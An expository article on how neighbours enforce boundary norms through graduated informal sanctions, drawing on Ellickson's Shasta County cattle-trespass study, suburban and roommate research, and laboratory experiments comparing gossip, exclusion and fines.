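# Graduated self-help sanctions: how neighbours enforce boundary norms without courts

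## Neighbours, boundary norms and sanctions without courts

Graduated self-help sanctions are penalties that private people impose on someone who has wronged them, mild at first and harsher if the wrong continues. Neighbours are the classic case, because things cross their shared boundary and most incidents are not worth the cost of going to court. Legal scholars, anthropologists and sociologists have described such penalties among cattle ranchers, lobster fishers and suburban homeowners.

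Suppose a cow gets through a fence and spends the night eating a neighbour's grass. People in the district agree that owners should keep their animals off other people's land. This is a *boundary norm*, an informal rule shared by neighbours about what may cross from one person's domain into another's. The cow's entry is a *crossing*, whether its owner opened the gate on purpose, forgot to shut it or didn't know that a post had rotted. If the neighbour responds himself or with the help of other private people, without a court or an official, he is using *self-help*. If he does nothing and bears the small loss, he is *lumping* it. A *sanction* is any response that makes the cow's owner lose something, whether money, time, an animal or his good name.

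A neighbour may respond to the first stray animal with only a telephone call, to the fifth by spreading a story around the district, and to the tenth by threatening to shoot. A *sanction ladder* is an order of responses like this, from mild to severe, and each response is a step. *Graduated sanctioning* is punishment that increases with the offender's record, a term the political scientist Elinor Ostrom helped popularise. *Strict sanctioning* applies the same severity, usually high, from the first breach.

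### The Shasta County study

Much of the scholarly discussion of such ladders goes back to the fieldwork in *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986), which describes how rural landowners in Shasta County, at the northern end of California's Central Valley, deal with one another's stray livestock. Robert Ellickson, a professor of property law, went there to test the economist Ronald Coase's parable of a rancher and a farmer who bargain over straying cattle from whatever liability rule the law sets. Shasta County made a good test because the rule varied from place to place. In "open range", which covered most of the county, a cattle owner did not have to pay for accidental trespass on unfenced land. In "closed range", he had to pay even if he had not been careless. The county's governing board closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain in 1973, and in 1982 it rejected a petition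 to do the same at nearby Oak Run.

Ellickson found no dispute over strays in which the side of the line changed the settlement, as it would have if the law governed these dealings. Nearly all residents believed that owners were responsible for their animals wherever they wandered, and the cattlemen mostly gave moral reasons. One compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that another man's wife had cooked.

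The evidence comes from 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners northeast of Redding, the county seat: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small rural lots whose owners might keep an animal or two as a hobby. Seventeen of these interviews lasted between an hour and a half and two hours, and eight were by telephone and averaged fifteen minutes. Ellickson also interviewed fifty people he called specialists, including judges, attorneys, insurance adjusters, fence contractors and the county officials who handle strays. Several people belonged to both groups, so the total is 73. He used no fixed questionnaire, partly because he feared that a formal list would make people uneasy. He checked what they told him against aerial photographs and court files.

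He acknowledges that his sample was small and not random. He sought out people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over range closures, so his landowners were probably older, better off and longer settled than average. Cooperative people were also more likely to talk to him. He suspected that a few had retold events in their own favour, though he often heard several versions of the same event and could compare them.

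Interviews like these are good evidence of what people think proper, and decent evidence that a kind of response exists, particularly when the speaker admits something discreditable, as six landowners did when they volunteered that they had threatened to kill a neighbour's stray. They are much weaker evidence of how often a response occurs, and Ellickson admits that he could not tell how often residents really resort to violence against animals. They are weakest as evidence of effects. A man who reports that gossip drew an apology from a rude cattleman may be right, but his story cannot show how many other cattlemen mend their fences for fear of gossip. In *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book that Ellickson later made from this research, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson complains that his evidence on gossip consists of general remarks and self-reports, which he accepts uncritically.

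Yngvesson also disputes Ellickson's reading of the near-absence of lawsuits as a sign that neighbourly norms forbid them. She suggests that some victims accept their losses because they have few other options, since criminal courts tend to dismiss quarrels between neighbours and a civil suit may cost more than the claim is worth. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, adds that law can matter even where lawsuits are few, because the practice of ownership, including where fences run, is itself partly a product of law. Both objections count against Ellickson's larger claim that neighbours keep order beyond the reach of the law. They do much less damage to his record of how people responded to stray cattle, and court files support his narrower finding that almost nobody sued.

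### Why neighbours there can punish each other

To punish a neighbour, a person needs something to withhold or damage, and needs to know who has earned the punishment. Most pairs of neighbours in rural Shasta County had both, because they dealt with each other over water supply, fence repairs, controlled burns, social events and the volunteer fire department. Sociologists call such many-sided relationships *multiplex*, unlike the single-purpose tie between a driver and a toll collector. Each kind of dealing gives neighbours a way to be generous or difficult, and they keep a rough *mental account* of favours and harms across all of them.

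Most residents also expected to go on dealing with each other for years, which gives a small penalty extra force because others may follow. A longtime resident who had also lived in a city suburb told Ellickson that people gossiped far more around Oak Run. Some ranching families had lived in the area for generations and planned to stay, and a member who was slow or rude about fetching a stray could worry about damaging the family's reputation.

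The norms held less well where neighbours had weaker ties. The cattlemen Ellickson calls traditionalists, who let their herds roam unfenced mountain forest in summer, were less scrupulous about strays than ranchers who kept their animals behind fences. Ellickson thinks this may be because they had fewer and shorter-lived dealings with the people who met their cattle. The extreme case was a rancher he calls Frank Ellis, who had been in the county about ten years and cared little for his reputation among his smaller neighbours. They complained to the Cattlemen's Association, reasoning that a big operator would at least care what other big operators thought, but Ellis did not.

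In his later book, *Order Without Law* (1991), Ellickson combined these features in the idea of a *close-knit group*, in which informal power is widely spread and news about members' conduct travels easily. The definition does not include size. An anonymous review on the blog Astral Codex Ten repeats his contrast between a small remote island, which is very close-knit, and the patrons of a singles bar at O'Hare Airport, who are not. The reviewer also rightly regrets that nobody knows how many people the Shasta order covered. The only firm figure is an upper limit of 6,784, the 1980 population of the census division that contained the study area.

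It is debatable whether the whole area was close-knit. Yngvesson asks who belongs to the group, and notes that ranchette owners were mostly newcomers with fewer allies and weaker links to county officials than the cattlemen had. Ranchers also had more power than ranchette owners. It seems safer to treat close-knittedness as a matter of degree, and to assume that Ellickson's account best fits dealings among ranchers.

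### The order of sanctions

For people who did not control their stock, Ellickson found four kinds of countermeasure, which he ranked from the least serious to the most:

1. self-help, in which the victim or other private people hit back;
2. a complaint to county officials;
3. a request for payment that the victim makes himself, with no lawyer involved;
4. a formal claim at law, such as a suit for damages.

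Before any sanction, the neighbourly thing to do when a stray appears is to telephone its owner and help him get it back. Residents regarded the call as a service, not a complaint, since the owner has a valuable animal on the loose. An owner who is a good neighbour thanks the caller, apologises and, if need be, brings a truck to fetch the animal. One who has had the call and still does not come can no longer plead ignorance.

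Negative gossip is the mildest form of self-help. If it fails, people think a victim is justified in going further, first by driving the trespassing animals somewhere awkward for their owner, then by threatening to kill them, and finally by injuring or killing them.

Killing a neighbour's trespassing steer was a crime in California, while billing him for the hay it had eaten was lawful and would often have cost him less. Yet Ellickson's list puts shooting the steer under self-help, the mildest category, and the bill two places higher. One rancher who had paid for the boarding of his strays called the other man's pursuit of the money a "cheap move". Residents thought neighbours should work out their problems between themselves, so they saw a cash settlement as something for strangers and hiring a lawyer as an escalation. On this reading, the list ranks sanctions more by how far they take a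 quarrel beyond the two neighbours than by how much damage they do. Ellickson himself says only that the law gains more force as the sanctions become more serious. He was also ranking whole categories, so a dead bull may well have caused more bitterness than a polite request for fifty dollars.

Residents were emphatic about neighbourliness and could give many examples, but none recited these four steps to him or stated a general formula for how a rural resident should behave. The ladder is a scholar's reconstruction from practice, and people followed it differently even within the county. Longtime ranchers did not involve officials unless rustlers had taken their animals. Ranchette owners, especially those with little rural experience, sometimes called the county quite early.

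Schneider (1990), in *Social Structure and Social Control*, reviews the sociologist M. P. Baumgartner's study of "Hampton", a suburb of New York City with 16,000 residents. Neighbours there put up with barking dogs and loud music, approached the offender in a conciliatory way, or quietly avoided him. They rarely confronted him or complained to an official, and when they did complain, it was usually anonymously. Baumgartner attributes this to weak ties among people who expect to move away. Schneider doubts that she has shown this, because she gives little direct evidence about Hampton's social structure and does not rule out other explanations, such as a shared belief that conflict is wrong.

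Maine's lobster grounds are near the other extreme. According to *Lobstermen's rules*, an article in the trade magazine National Fisherman, people send a lobsterman a gentler message by leaving his traps open and empty. In severe cases, people have sunk boats, burned docks and shot lobstermen.

Survey work points the same way. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people how appropriate they found various responses to bad or odd behaviour. In countries where people rated physical confrontation and ostracism as less appropriate, they rated gossip as more appropriate. The study used convenience samples and scenarios such as someone wearing headphones at a funeral, so it measures attitudes and bears only loosely on how neighbours handle disputes over cattle.

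People do not always begin with gossip, either. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, collected 1,507 reports from 257 people and found that gossip was more likely when the breach was severe and the punisher had little power. Direct confrontation was more likely when the punisher was also the victim. People with little power may gossip because it is the strongest sanction available to them.

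### When a sanction deters

A simple condition helps in comparing the steps. A person who is weighing a crossing will hold back if

p × S > g

where *p* is the chance, as he sees it, that the crossing will bring a sanction, *S* is what the sanction would cost him, and *g* is what he stands to gain. This is the ordinary economics of deterrence. Ellickson states no such formula, but his article supplies prices to put into it.

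He reports that ranchers sometimes gave someone else's stray animal perhaps $10 to $100 worth of feed before it went home. A yearling fetched about $375 at auction in 1982. If an owner could save $30 by leaving a yearling on the pasture of a neighbour who might shoot it, he is better off fetching it if he puts the chance of losing it above 8 per cent ($30 ÷ $375). If the feed is worth $100, the chance has to exceed about 27 per cent.

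If he instead leaves ten yearlings, each saving him $30, and the neighbour is still likely to shoot only one, he gains $300, and the threat deters him only if the chance of a shooting is above 80 per cent. The threat of losing one animal is therefore a strong deterrent to a man with one stray but not to a man who turns out a herd.

A close-knit group raises both *p* and *S* in the condition. It raises *p* because news travels and other people learn who did what, and it raises *S* because members deal with each other in many ways, so an offender has more to lose. For a family with three generations in the county, the *S* from gossip might exceed the value of a steer. For Frank Ellis it was close to zero, so no value of *p* would make any difference.

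Neighbours also follow boundary norms for reasons other than weighing the consequences, such as guilt and habit. When cattle belonging to a rancher whom Ellickson calls Kevin O'Hara got through a broken fence and destroyed less than $100 worth of a neighbour's corn, O'Hara had to work hard to make the neighbour accept payment. Nobody was threatening him, but he "felt responsible". People who have always rung the owner and fetched the stray do so out of habit, without making that calculation.

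The largest omission is accidental straying. Most strays get through ageing fences, which no rancher with miles of fencing can keep tight, and their owner did not choose to let them out. The condition can then apply only to his earlier choice of how much care to take. In that case, *g* is the money and work he saves by not mending the fence, and the sanctions apply to any strays that result. Even careful owners will lose a few animals over the boundary each year, and no penalty will prevent that.

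The condition also describes only the offender's side. Somebody has to carry out the sanction, which takes time, tries the temper and risks the offender hitting back. At worst the two drift into a *feud*, a chain of retaliation in which each treats his own act as the answer to the other's wrong. A victim who fears this may do nothing, and if the offender can tell, *p* is already close to zero.

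## Tolerance, running accounts and polite notice

Some victims do nothing because they fear a quarrel, but people in Shasta County mostly put up with an isolated stray because they thought a decent neighbour would. Ellickson treats this tolerance as a norm, under which an owner ought to control his cattle but his neighbour ought to accept the damage if it is small and doesn't keep happening.

### Bearing the loss

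Landowners northeast of Redding took little offence at losing a little grass to stray cattle because they already lost grass to wild animals every year. The area lies on a deer migration route, and in late winter and early spring thousands of deer and elk pass through, jumping the barbed wire. One rancher expected to find 30 to 40 deer in his hayfield on a winter night. John Woodbury, an alfalfa farmer who had campaigned for the range closure at Round Mountain, said that deer and elk had eaten more of his crop than the mountain cattle ever had.

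Most residents also expected to be at fault themselves sooner or later. Even ranchette owners without livestock usually kept several dogs, and a loose dog can harass or kill a neighbour's animals. When Ellickson asked people why they did not press for money, all who gave a reason gave the same one as Pete Schultz, an attorney who also ranched, who said, "I hope they'll do the same for me."

A cattleman who finds another man's brand in his herd will normally tell the owner, but separating one animal from a herd is a lot of work, so the two often agree to leave it until the next gathering, which may be months off. The finder feeds it in the meantime, and the largest ranchers Ellickson interviewed in the area said they had never charged or been charged for this. If the finder doesn't recognise the brand, he takes the animal along on his next drive to the auction yard at Cottonwood, where a state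 brand inspector traces the owner. The inspector estimated that ranchers left about 300 strays a year there, typically without asking for anything in return.

Some arithmetic shows when this pays. Suppose that in a year a neighbour's cattle eat *a* dollars' worth of a rancher's feed, and the rancher's own cattle eat *b* dollars' worth of the neighbour's. If each man bills the other, the rancher comes out even, less *c*, which is whatever the billing costs him in time, money and ill feeling. If neither sends a bill, he is down by *a* − *b*. He therefore does better by lumping as long as

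a − b < c

A neighbour who has lost $100 of feed and taken $80 gives up $20 by keeping quiet, and it would be hard to draw up a bill, argue over it and collect the money for less. Ellickson argues that where the risks are symmetrical, the losses even out over time and nobody has to spend anything on settling them. In Shasta County *c* was also unusually high, because residents regarded a demand for money as unneighbourly.

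### Keeping a running account

The losses do not always even out. If one rancher's cattle keep getting into the same farmer's field, people expect the farmer to remember the small losses and add them to his mental account with that rancher. The account covers all their dealings, so a farmer who has lost feed may be content if he is in the rancher's debt over water. If the overall balance becomes too uneven, the neighbour on the losing side begins to feel taken advantage of, and residents think he is within his rights to act.

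A neighbour may prefer a credit in this account to repayment. Frank Ellis's cattle once ate six to seven tons of baled hay belonging to Larry Brennan, who put the loss at $300 to $500, roughly the price of a yearling. Ellis told Brennan to "come down and take some hay" from his barn, but Brennan refused. He thought he should not have stacked the bales on unfenced land, and he preferred to keep Ellis in his debt because he expected that to give him more leverage over Ellis's later behaviour. He also had a strong legal claim for intentional trespass but didn't know it.

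Whether this was shrewd depends on Ellis. His offer suggests he recognised some obligation to Brennan, but he cared so little for his neighbours' opinion that an unpaid favour may not have bothered him much. Brennan gave up hay worth several hundred dollars for a claim that depended entirely on Ellis's own sense of what he owed.

Each neighbour keeps his own accounts, which nobody audits, and there is no agreed rate for converting an evening spent fighting a grass fire into bales of hay. Ellickson quotes a study of small-town life by the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman, who found that people there also kept track of who owed whom, and that this was acceptable "so long as one does not openly confront others with unbalanced accounts". This reticence spares people much haggling, but it also means that two neighbours can each believe for years that the other is behind, and discover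 the disagreement only when one of them acts on that belief.

### Telling the owner

A victim who absorbs the loss will usually still telephone the neighbour responsible. The Mortons and the Shellworths, two ranching families near Oak Run, were known as good neighbours partly because they responded to such calls promptly and with an apology. A call is useful even when nobody intends it as a complaint.

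The most obvious function of polite notice is to inform the owner that an animal has strayed. An owner with animals spread over a large ranch may not know that one is missing, and until he does, he can't fetch it or mend the fence. The caller has to know whom to ring, which is easier for ranchers than for ranchette owners, who often can't read a brand. Ranchette owners may call the county instead, and its officials pass the message on.

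The reply to the call also helps the victim tell an accident from indifference. In about 1978 Tom Hailey, whose family had owned forest near Oak Run for three generations, found Curtis McCall's cattle on his partly fenced land and suspected that McCall had brought them in through a gate. When Hailey confronted him, McCall acted as if it had been an accident. Hailey later found a salt block there, which he could fairly assume McCall had put out for his herd, and he concluded that McCall had trespassed on purpose and then lied about it. He took the block and went to an attorney, a very unusual step in that district.

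McCall's story also shows that a polite answer proves little by itself. Making an excuse takes less effort than coming out at night with a truck or mending a fence, so a victim learns more from what the owner does in the following weeks, and still more if the cattle come back.

Finally, notice affects how the victim and others see a later, harsher step. Ellickson found that victims who resorted to violence against strays felt more justified if they had given a warning first. A warning gives the owner a chance to put things right, so bystanders who would condemn a man for shooting a stray on its first visit may take his side if he warns the owner and the animal keeps coming back.

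### Neighbours who would rather not say anything

Outside ranching country the mildest responses are much the same, but people may have very different reasons for them. Baumgartner's *The Moral Order of a Suburb* (1988) is the fullest account of restraint among suburban neighbours, based, according to the book's description, on twelve months of research in "Hampton" and hundreds of in-depth interviews. Residents who raised a problem gently generally got a gentle answer. The few who went to an official usually kept their names out of it, even when that removed any chance of a result.

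Baumgartner's explanation, that ties are weak and people expect to move, is almost the reverse of Ellickson's. A Shasta rancher who put up with a stray could collect a favour in return later. Hampton's residents seldom did business with their neighbours and learned little about them over the years, so they had hardly any favours or debts to keep track of. If she is right, people in a place like Hampton earn no credit by lumping a grievance. They just absorb the loss or avoid the person who caused it.

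Schneider complains about Baumgartner's evidence, noting for example that she never says whether she lived in the town. He also usefully questions whether Hampton's sanctions are as weak as she says, since she reports little about how they felt to the people who received them. In a place where nobody shouts, a neighbour who stops saying good morning may be delivering quite a severe rebuke. Schneider would judge the strength of social control by whether it achieves its purpose. By that test, a quiet street could be one where mild disapproval works very well, or one where there is not much to disapprove of.

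In some city neighbourhoods, residents do speak up. *Can Conflict Create Good Community?*, an article in the sociology magazine Contexts, describes a "live and let live" outlook in the Riverwest neighbourhood, where residents who have had enough confront the neighbour or approach someone in their network who might have influence with him. They tend to turn to city agencies and the police last.

### How complaints start and harden

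Roommates show more clearly than ranchers how one response gives way to the next, because they meet every day and talk freely about their troubles. Emerson (2008), in *Responding to Roommate Troubles*, analysed 184 accounts of problems between roommates, most of them interviews that sociology students held with friends and acquaintances between 1993 and 1996. He sorted the responses into three kinds: managing the problem alone, complaining to the roommate, and withdrawing from or punishing the roommate.

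Managing the problem includes many things an outsider would take for doing nothing. Students put on headphones to drown out the television, slept on a library bench, hid their food, or washed the other person's dishes along with their own. Emerson objects to scholars calling this "lumping", as if the victim had simply failed to act. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Shasta County, where a rancher who feeds a stray for two months and then trucks it to the auction yard is going to some trouble to keep the peace.

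When students did complain, they usually softened it. One woman raised the cleaning with her roommate but left out the food, so that she would not seem to have "a whole list". Another left cheerful notes about dirty dishes addressed to all the "girls" in the apartment, although she knew whose dishes they were. Emerson thinks students did this because they wanted to avoid a row and because, with no authority over each other, they could only get a change by persuading the person who had to make it. A blunt accusation usually brings a denial or an accusation in return.

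Management could come before or after complaint. Some students started hiding their food only after they had complained and the roommate had broken an agreement about it. Students turned to harsher responses after they had tried milder ones and given up on the relationship. One student could not get his roommate to stop using a strong-smelling hair-loss treatment, so he began switching off the alarm clock they both relied on, going alone to their eight o'clock class and watching the roommate arrive half an hour late. In another room, a student's polite requests for quiet at night got a hostile answer, and the dormitory's resident assistant did not step in. The student then began waking her roommate on purpose in the mornings, and the quarrel escalated to soiled bedding and needles in a mattress.

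In these cases, the student came to judge the roommate's motives more harshly. At first, the student thought the roommate might not have noticed the noise. After several requests, the student believed the roommate was making it knowingly, so they stopped asking how to fix the problem and started thinking about what the roommate deserved.

Emerson's evidence also supports the point about justification. Fellow students and dormitory officials expected anyone with a grievance to have complained directly before calling the matter hopeless. In 20 of the 61 cases in campus housing, someone went to the dormitory staff, usually after repeated attempts to settle things privately.

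Emerson chose accounts partly because they were rich or unusual, and the interviewers asked about serious problems. An account of a roommate who turned the music down after one request, and kept it down, would rarely have made it into the collection. So the study shows how complaints escalate but cannot show how often they work.

### Talk compared with penalties

Laboratory experiments can measure the effect of words that no penalty backs up. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues tested 165 people in 33 groups of five. Each group shared a computer screen of tokens worth two cents apiece, which players collected by steering a figure across a grid. The tokens grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left. In a four-minute period, a greedy group would collect little more than the 210 tokens on the screen at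 the start, while a patient one could collect about 665.

Every group played six periods. In either the first three or the last three, players could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, they could exchange text messages before play began, fine each other during it, or both. A fine cost the punisher one token and the target two.

When groups began without talk or fines, they stripped the screen of tokens within about 90 seconds. In the statistical model, a group's harvest starts at roughly 298 tokens a period. Talk adds about 92, and fines alone add about 4 (standard error 22), which is no detectable effect.

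The gains from talk also lasted after the talking stopped. Groups that could exchange messages in the first three periods did not earn significantly less in the last three, when they no longer could, though those last periods totalled only twelve minutes. Groups that had both messages and fines earned less once they lost them, and the drop appeared where players had actually used the fines. The experimenters think that punishing eroded the agreements. But the groups that used fines may have been the ones with rule-breakers from the start, since the experimenters did not decide which groups would use them.

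Fines alone worked poorly, partly because a player who lost two tokens could not tell whether he had gone too fast, taken too many or strayed into someone else's corner. Fined players who had no chance to talk behaved no differently from the rest, but those who could exchange messages slowed down. Players also used the messages to scold people they thought were taking advantage. Similarly, a cattle owner who finds a steer injured, with no word from anybody, may not connect it with a gap in his fence a mile away.

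The experiment is weaker evidence about complaints than about agreements. Players wrote to each other before collecting, mostly to agree on when and where to harvest, and they often promised to leave the tokens alone for a set time. That is closer to two ranchers agreeing in spring who will mend which stretch of fence than to one phoning the other to complain about a cow. In his note on the study, *Science paper* (2010), Janssen stresses that the players were undergraduates and that the study was not meant to offer a general solution for shared resources.

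### Where mild responses fail

Silence is easy to misread. An owner who hears nothing may not know about the crossing, or he may assume that his neighbour doesn't mind, and each quiet year makes that assumption seem more reasonable. Hints are not much better. One of Emerson's students used to fluff up her pillows and jump into bed to show that she wanted to sleep, but her roommate went on talking and laughing on the telephone. Someone who complains after putting up with a thing for five years thinks he is finally saying what he has thought all along, while the other person takes the complaint as a change in the terms.

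Clear speech doesn't solve the problem of one-sided crossings. In the inequality above, *b* is close to zero for a ranchette owner with a vegetable garden and two well-behaved dogs who lives below a mountain herd. His losses keep rising, while the herd's owner has nothing to forgive him for. He can keep a mental account, but he has no way to balance it unless the two deal with each other over something else, such as water or fences. Ellickson noticed that people with few animals may see no benefit in "live and let live", which would explain why ranchers took this outlook more easily with each other.

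Notice also depends on the offender minding, at least a little, that he has caused trouble. Talk did well in the token experiments, and Allen Lee, a co-author, said in Arizona State University's *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) that cooperation broke down only when one or two members disregarded the rules their group had made. In one of Emerson's cases, a woman moved into a shared apartment and slept in the living room, where she regularly entertained her boyfriend in full view of the others. One of the other women, who was mortified, spoke to her directly. The newcomer answered that she was free to live as she liked and that the embarrassment was the other woman's problem. After that, the others stopped asking her to change and tried to get her to leave.

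## Gossip and the loss of a good name

An offender who doesn't care what his victim thinks may still care what everyone else thinks, so a victim whose polite calls have failed often starts talking to other people. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* defines gossip as one person telling another about a third who is absent or unaware of what they are saying. This definition includes praise, but gossip works as a sanction only when it damages the third person's reputation.

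### From a story to an apology

One Shasta County resident told Ellickson that he had deliberately used gossip to punish a cattleman who grazed his herd in the mountains. The cattleman had been "impolite" when he came to collect some strays, though most people would have forgiven the straying itself. After the resident spread the story, the cattleman apologised. Ellickson presumes that news of the apology then went round the district in the same way.

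Gossip about stray cattle can produce an apology only if, among other things, somebody knows who owns them. Brad Bogue, the county's Animal Control Officer, said that only half the people who called him about a stray knew its owner. Most of these callers were ranchette owners, and ranchers would probably have done better. A victim who can't name the owner can complain only about mountain cattlemen in general, which gives no individual cattleman much reason to change.

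The victim also has to take the trouble to tell people. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as a punishment that takes little effort but carries the risk that the target will find out who has been talking. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the psychologist Michele Gelfand calls it a puzzle that people spend time and energy giving away information that might be valuable. Anger may be part of the reason, since according to Feinberg, Cheng and Willer (2012), in *Gossip as an effective and low-cost form of punishment*, bad feeling about a wrong moves people to talk about it. They may also have no better option. *Gossip as Social Control* draws on interviews with 251 physicists and biologists in the United States, Britain and India, who were often unwilling or unable to take formal action against conduct they thought unethical, and gossiped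 to warn others instead.

Listeners then have to agree that the target did something wrong, and a newcomer may not know the local rule. In the experiments in *Gossiping About Deviance*, pairs of students who had never met watched a short video of campus life. In some versions a person dropped litter or cleaned it up. Those who saw either reported a better understanding of campus norms and more desire to gossip about the video than those who saw neither. In a second study the pairs could talk. They gossiped about the littering or cleaning, and those who gossiped more tended to come away with a clearer idea of the norm. If neighbours respond as these students did, a story about a rude cattleman also teaches a new ranchette owner how people ought to collect a stray.

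A listener who disapproves of what he hears can refuse the offender a favour or deal with someone else. Ranchers can't choose who owns the land next door, so they can't avoid a neighbour entirely, but they can choose whom to invite to supper and whom to lend a trailer. A listener may still do nothing, because either response could leave him worse off. If the offender owns the only hay baler nearby, people may think less of him and still be pleasant to him.

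Finally, the offender must learn or suspect that people are talking, and believe that he can repair his reputation. An old ranching family's worry about its reputation is a strong reason to behave well in the first place. But Ellickson suggests that such families feared permanent damage to their names, and a man who thinks his name is lost for good has nothing to gain from apologising. The impolite cattleman presumably expected people to accept his apology.

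The complaint to the Cattlemen's Association about Frank Ellis failed on this last point. The Association's president told the county supervisors that Ellis, who had been in the county for ten years, hadn't been there "all that long".

### How far the news has to travel

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund modelled *indirect reciprocity*, a kind of cooperation that depends on reputation. *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure* sums it up as "I help you, and somebody else will help me". A person earns a reputation by how he treats others, and word spreads to people who have never dealt with him.

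Models of this kind give a simple condition for cooperation to last. Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* and is worth *b* to the person he helps. Everyone helps a person unless they know that he has refused to help others, and if they know nothing about him they help. Let *q* be the chance that the next person he meets knows his record. Someone who always helps pays *c* each time it is his turn to give, and receives *b* each time it is his turn to receive, so he ends up with *b* − *c*. Someone who never helps pays nothing and receives *b* only from people who haven't heard about him, which comes to (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is the better policy if

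b − c > (1 − q)b

which simplifies to

q > c/b

A fence repair might cost one neighbour $20 in time and wire and save the other $100. A man who always helps gains $80 over one turn giving help and one turn needing it. If he refuses, he saves the $20 but gets no help from neighbours who know he refused. If only one in ten would know, refusing brings him $90 on average, so he does better to refuse. If half would know, it brings him only $50. Helping and refusing bring the same gain when *q*, the share of neighbours who would know, is 20 per cent, which is the $20 cost divided by the $100 saving.

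This is the deterrence condition *p* × *S* > *g* again, with *q* as the chance of a sanction, the lost help *b* as its size and the saved effort *c* as the gain. The 20 per cent threshold is harder to reach than it sounds, because *q* is the chance that the news reaches a particular neighbour and that he acts on it. Suppose that victims can trace half of all offences to the right person, that a given neighbour hears of 70 per cent of those, and that he believes the story and acts on it half the time. Then *q* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 17.5 per cent, and a person does better by refusing to help. If victims could trace 60 per cent of offences, *q* would be 21 per cent and helping would be slightly better.

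The model makes several assumptions that don't fit neighbours very well:

- Two people meet only once, so a victim can never pay the offender back himself. Neighbours meet for years, and gossip doesn't have to do all the work.
- Everyone is willing to turn away a known refuser. If a third of the neighbours are too kind-hearted to do that, the news has to reach 30 per cent of people to have the same effect.
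- Nobody loses his good name by turning away someone who deserves it. In practice, a person who sees Jones refuse to help Smith may not know that Smith has refused everyone else, and may think badly of Jones. The reason has to travel along with the news.
- People give and receive equally often. A large rancher with his own crew and equipment may seldom need a neighbour's help, so his *b* is low and he has little to lose.
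- What people hear is true.

The model is most useful for showing where gossip is likely to fail. It is a poor guide to the exact level of *q* that a district needs, because nobody has measured *q* among neighbours and the costs and benefits of favours vary.

### Gossip in the laboratory

In *Research on Gossip*, Foster reviewed half a century of work from several disciplines and found that most of the evidence was ethnographic, with few measurements. Later experiments, in which researchers can control who hears what, have supplied some.

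Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) tested whether gossip could replace direct observation in a game of indirect reciprocity. According to *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016), they found that people based their cooperation on the reputations others had acquired through gossip. Gossip can work as a sanction only if listeners act on hearsay, and this finding supports that assumption.

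Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied what happens when listeners can also shut someone out. Their 216 participants, with an average age of about 20, played in nine sessions of 24. In each round, players in groups of four received 10 points worth 2.5 cents each and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally among the four. A player got back only half of each point he put in, so he always earned more by keeping his points, although all four did best if everybody put in everything. After each round, players learned what the others had given and moved to a new group, never meeting the same partner twice within a game.

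Everyone played three games of six rounds each. In the basic game, players only made contributions. In the gossip game, they could also send a note after each round about one of their partners to the people that partner would play with next. In the third game, the recipients of these notes could vote to exclude one player from the coming round. Two votes excluded a player, who then earned nothing that round.

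| Game | Average contribution over six rounds (out of 60) | Average in the first round (out of 10) | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.54 | 4.91 | falling |
| Gossip | 29.79 | 6.01 | falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.89 | 6.80 | rising |

The threat alone had some effect, since contributions were higher in the first round, before anyone had written a note. Players wrote notes on 85 per cent of occasions in the gossip game and 82 per cent in the game with exclusion. Players who gave less than their group's average drew more notes, and a bad reputation made exclusion more likely. In five of the six rounds with exclusion, the more generous players were more likely to write, which is another partial answer to Gelfand's question.

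Contributions fell over time in the game with gossip alone. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that players who heard about a selfish partner feared exploitation and gave less. All four players shared one fund, so a player could punish a selfish partner only by giving less, which also hurt the two innocent partners. Neighbours can often punish only the offender. A rancher who won't lend his trailer to a discourteous cattleman, for example, can still lend it to everyone else.

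Exclusion also seemed to reform people. Players raised their contributions by an average of 2.86 points between the round before their exclusion and the round after it, while players who had stayed in raised theirs by 0.26 points. Some of that gap would probably have appeared anyway, because excluded players had usually been giving little and had more room to improve. Exclusion in this game also lasted only one round, after which the player joined a new group and could earn again, whereas someone whose neighbours have stopped speaking to him doesn't know when the silence will end.

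Exclusion also reduced earnings in the early rounds, because it removed a contributor and shrank the fund. The game with exclusion did not produce the highest individual earnings until the fifth round, or the highest group earnings until the sixth. In a shorter game, players would have lost earnings to exclusion without the later gains.

### Gossip compared with fines

Wu and colleagues compared gossip with fines. They recruited 265 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned each to one of four conditions, in which players could write notes, fine each other, do both or do neither. The contribution game was much the same as in the experiment with exclusion, but it lasted four rounds and players could not exclude each other. Notes were free. Each point a player spent on a fine took three points from the target.

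Players who could write notes contributed an average of 7.44 points a round, compared with 6.38 for players who couldn't. If notes made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 5.1 per cent of the time, just above the conventional 5 per cent limit. Contributions averaged 7.22 with fines and 6.60 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results for earnings look more decisive. Over the four rounds, players with notes earned 64.3 points and players without them 55.9. Players who could fine each other earned 55.2, against 65.0 for those who couldn't. But notes helped mainly where players could also fine each other, adding about 13 points to their earnings, compared with only about 3 (implied by the published differences) where they couldn't. A likely reason is that players fined each other less when they could write notes instead, as the experimenters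 also observed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that gossip replaces costlier punishment more strongly than the claim that gossip by itself makes people much better off.

The players then played a different game with new partners, without notes or fines. One player could send up to 10 points to another, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the receiver decided how much to send back. People who had earlier been able to write notes sent 7.9 points, against 6.4 for the rest, and returned 40 per cent of what they received, against 32 per cent. So gossip may increase trust even after it ends, at least for two rounds.

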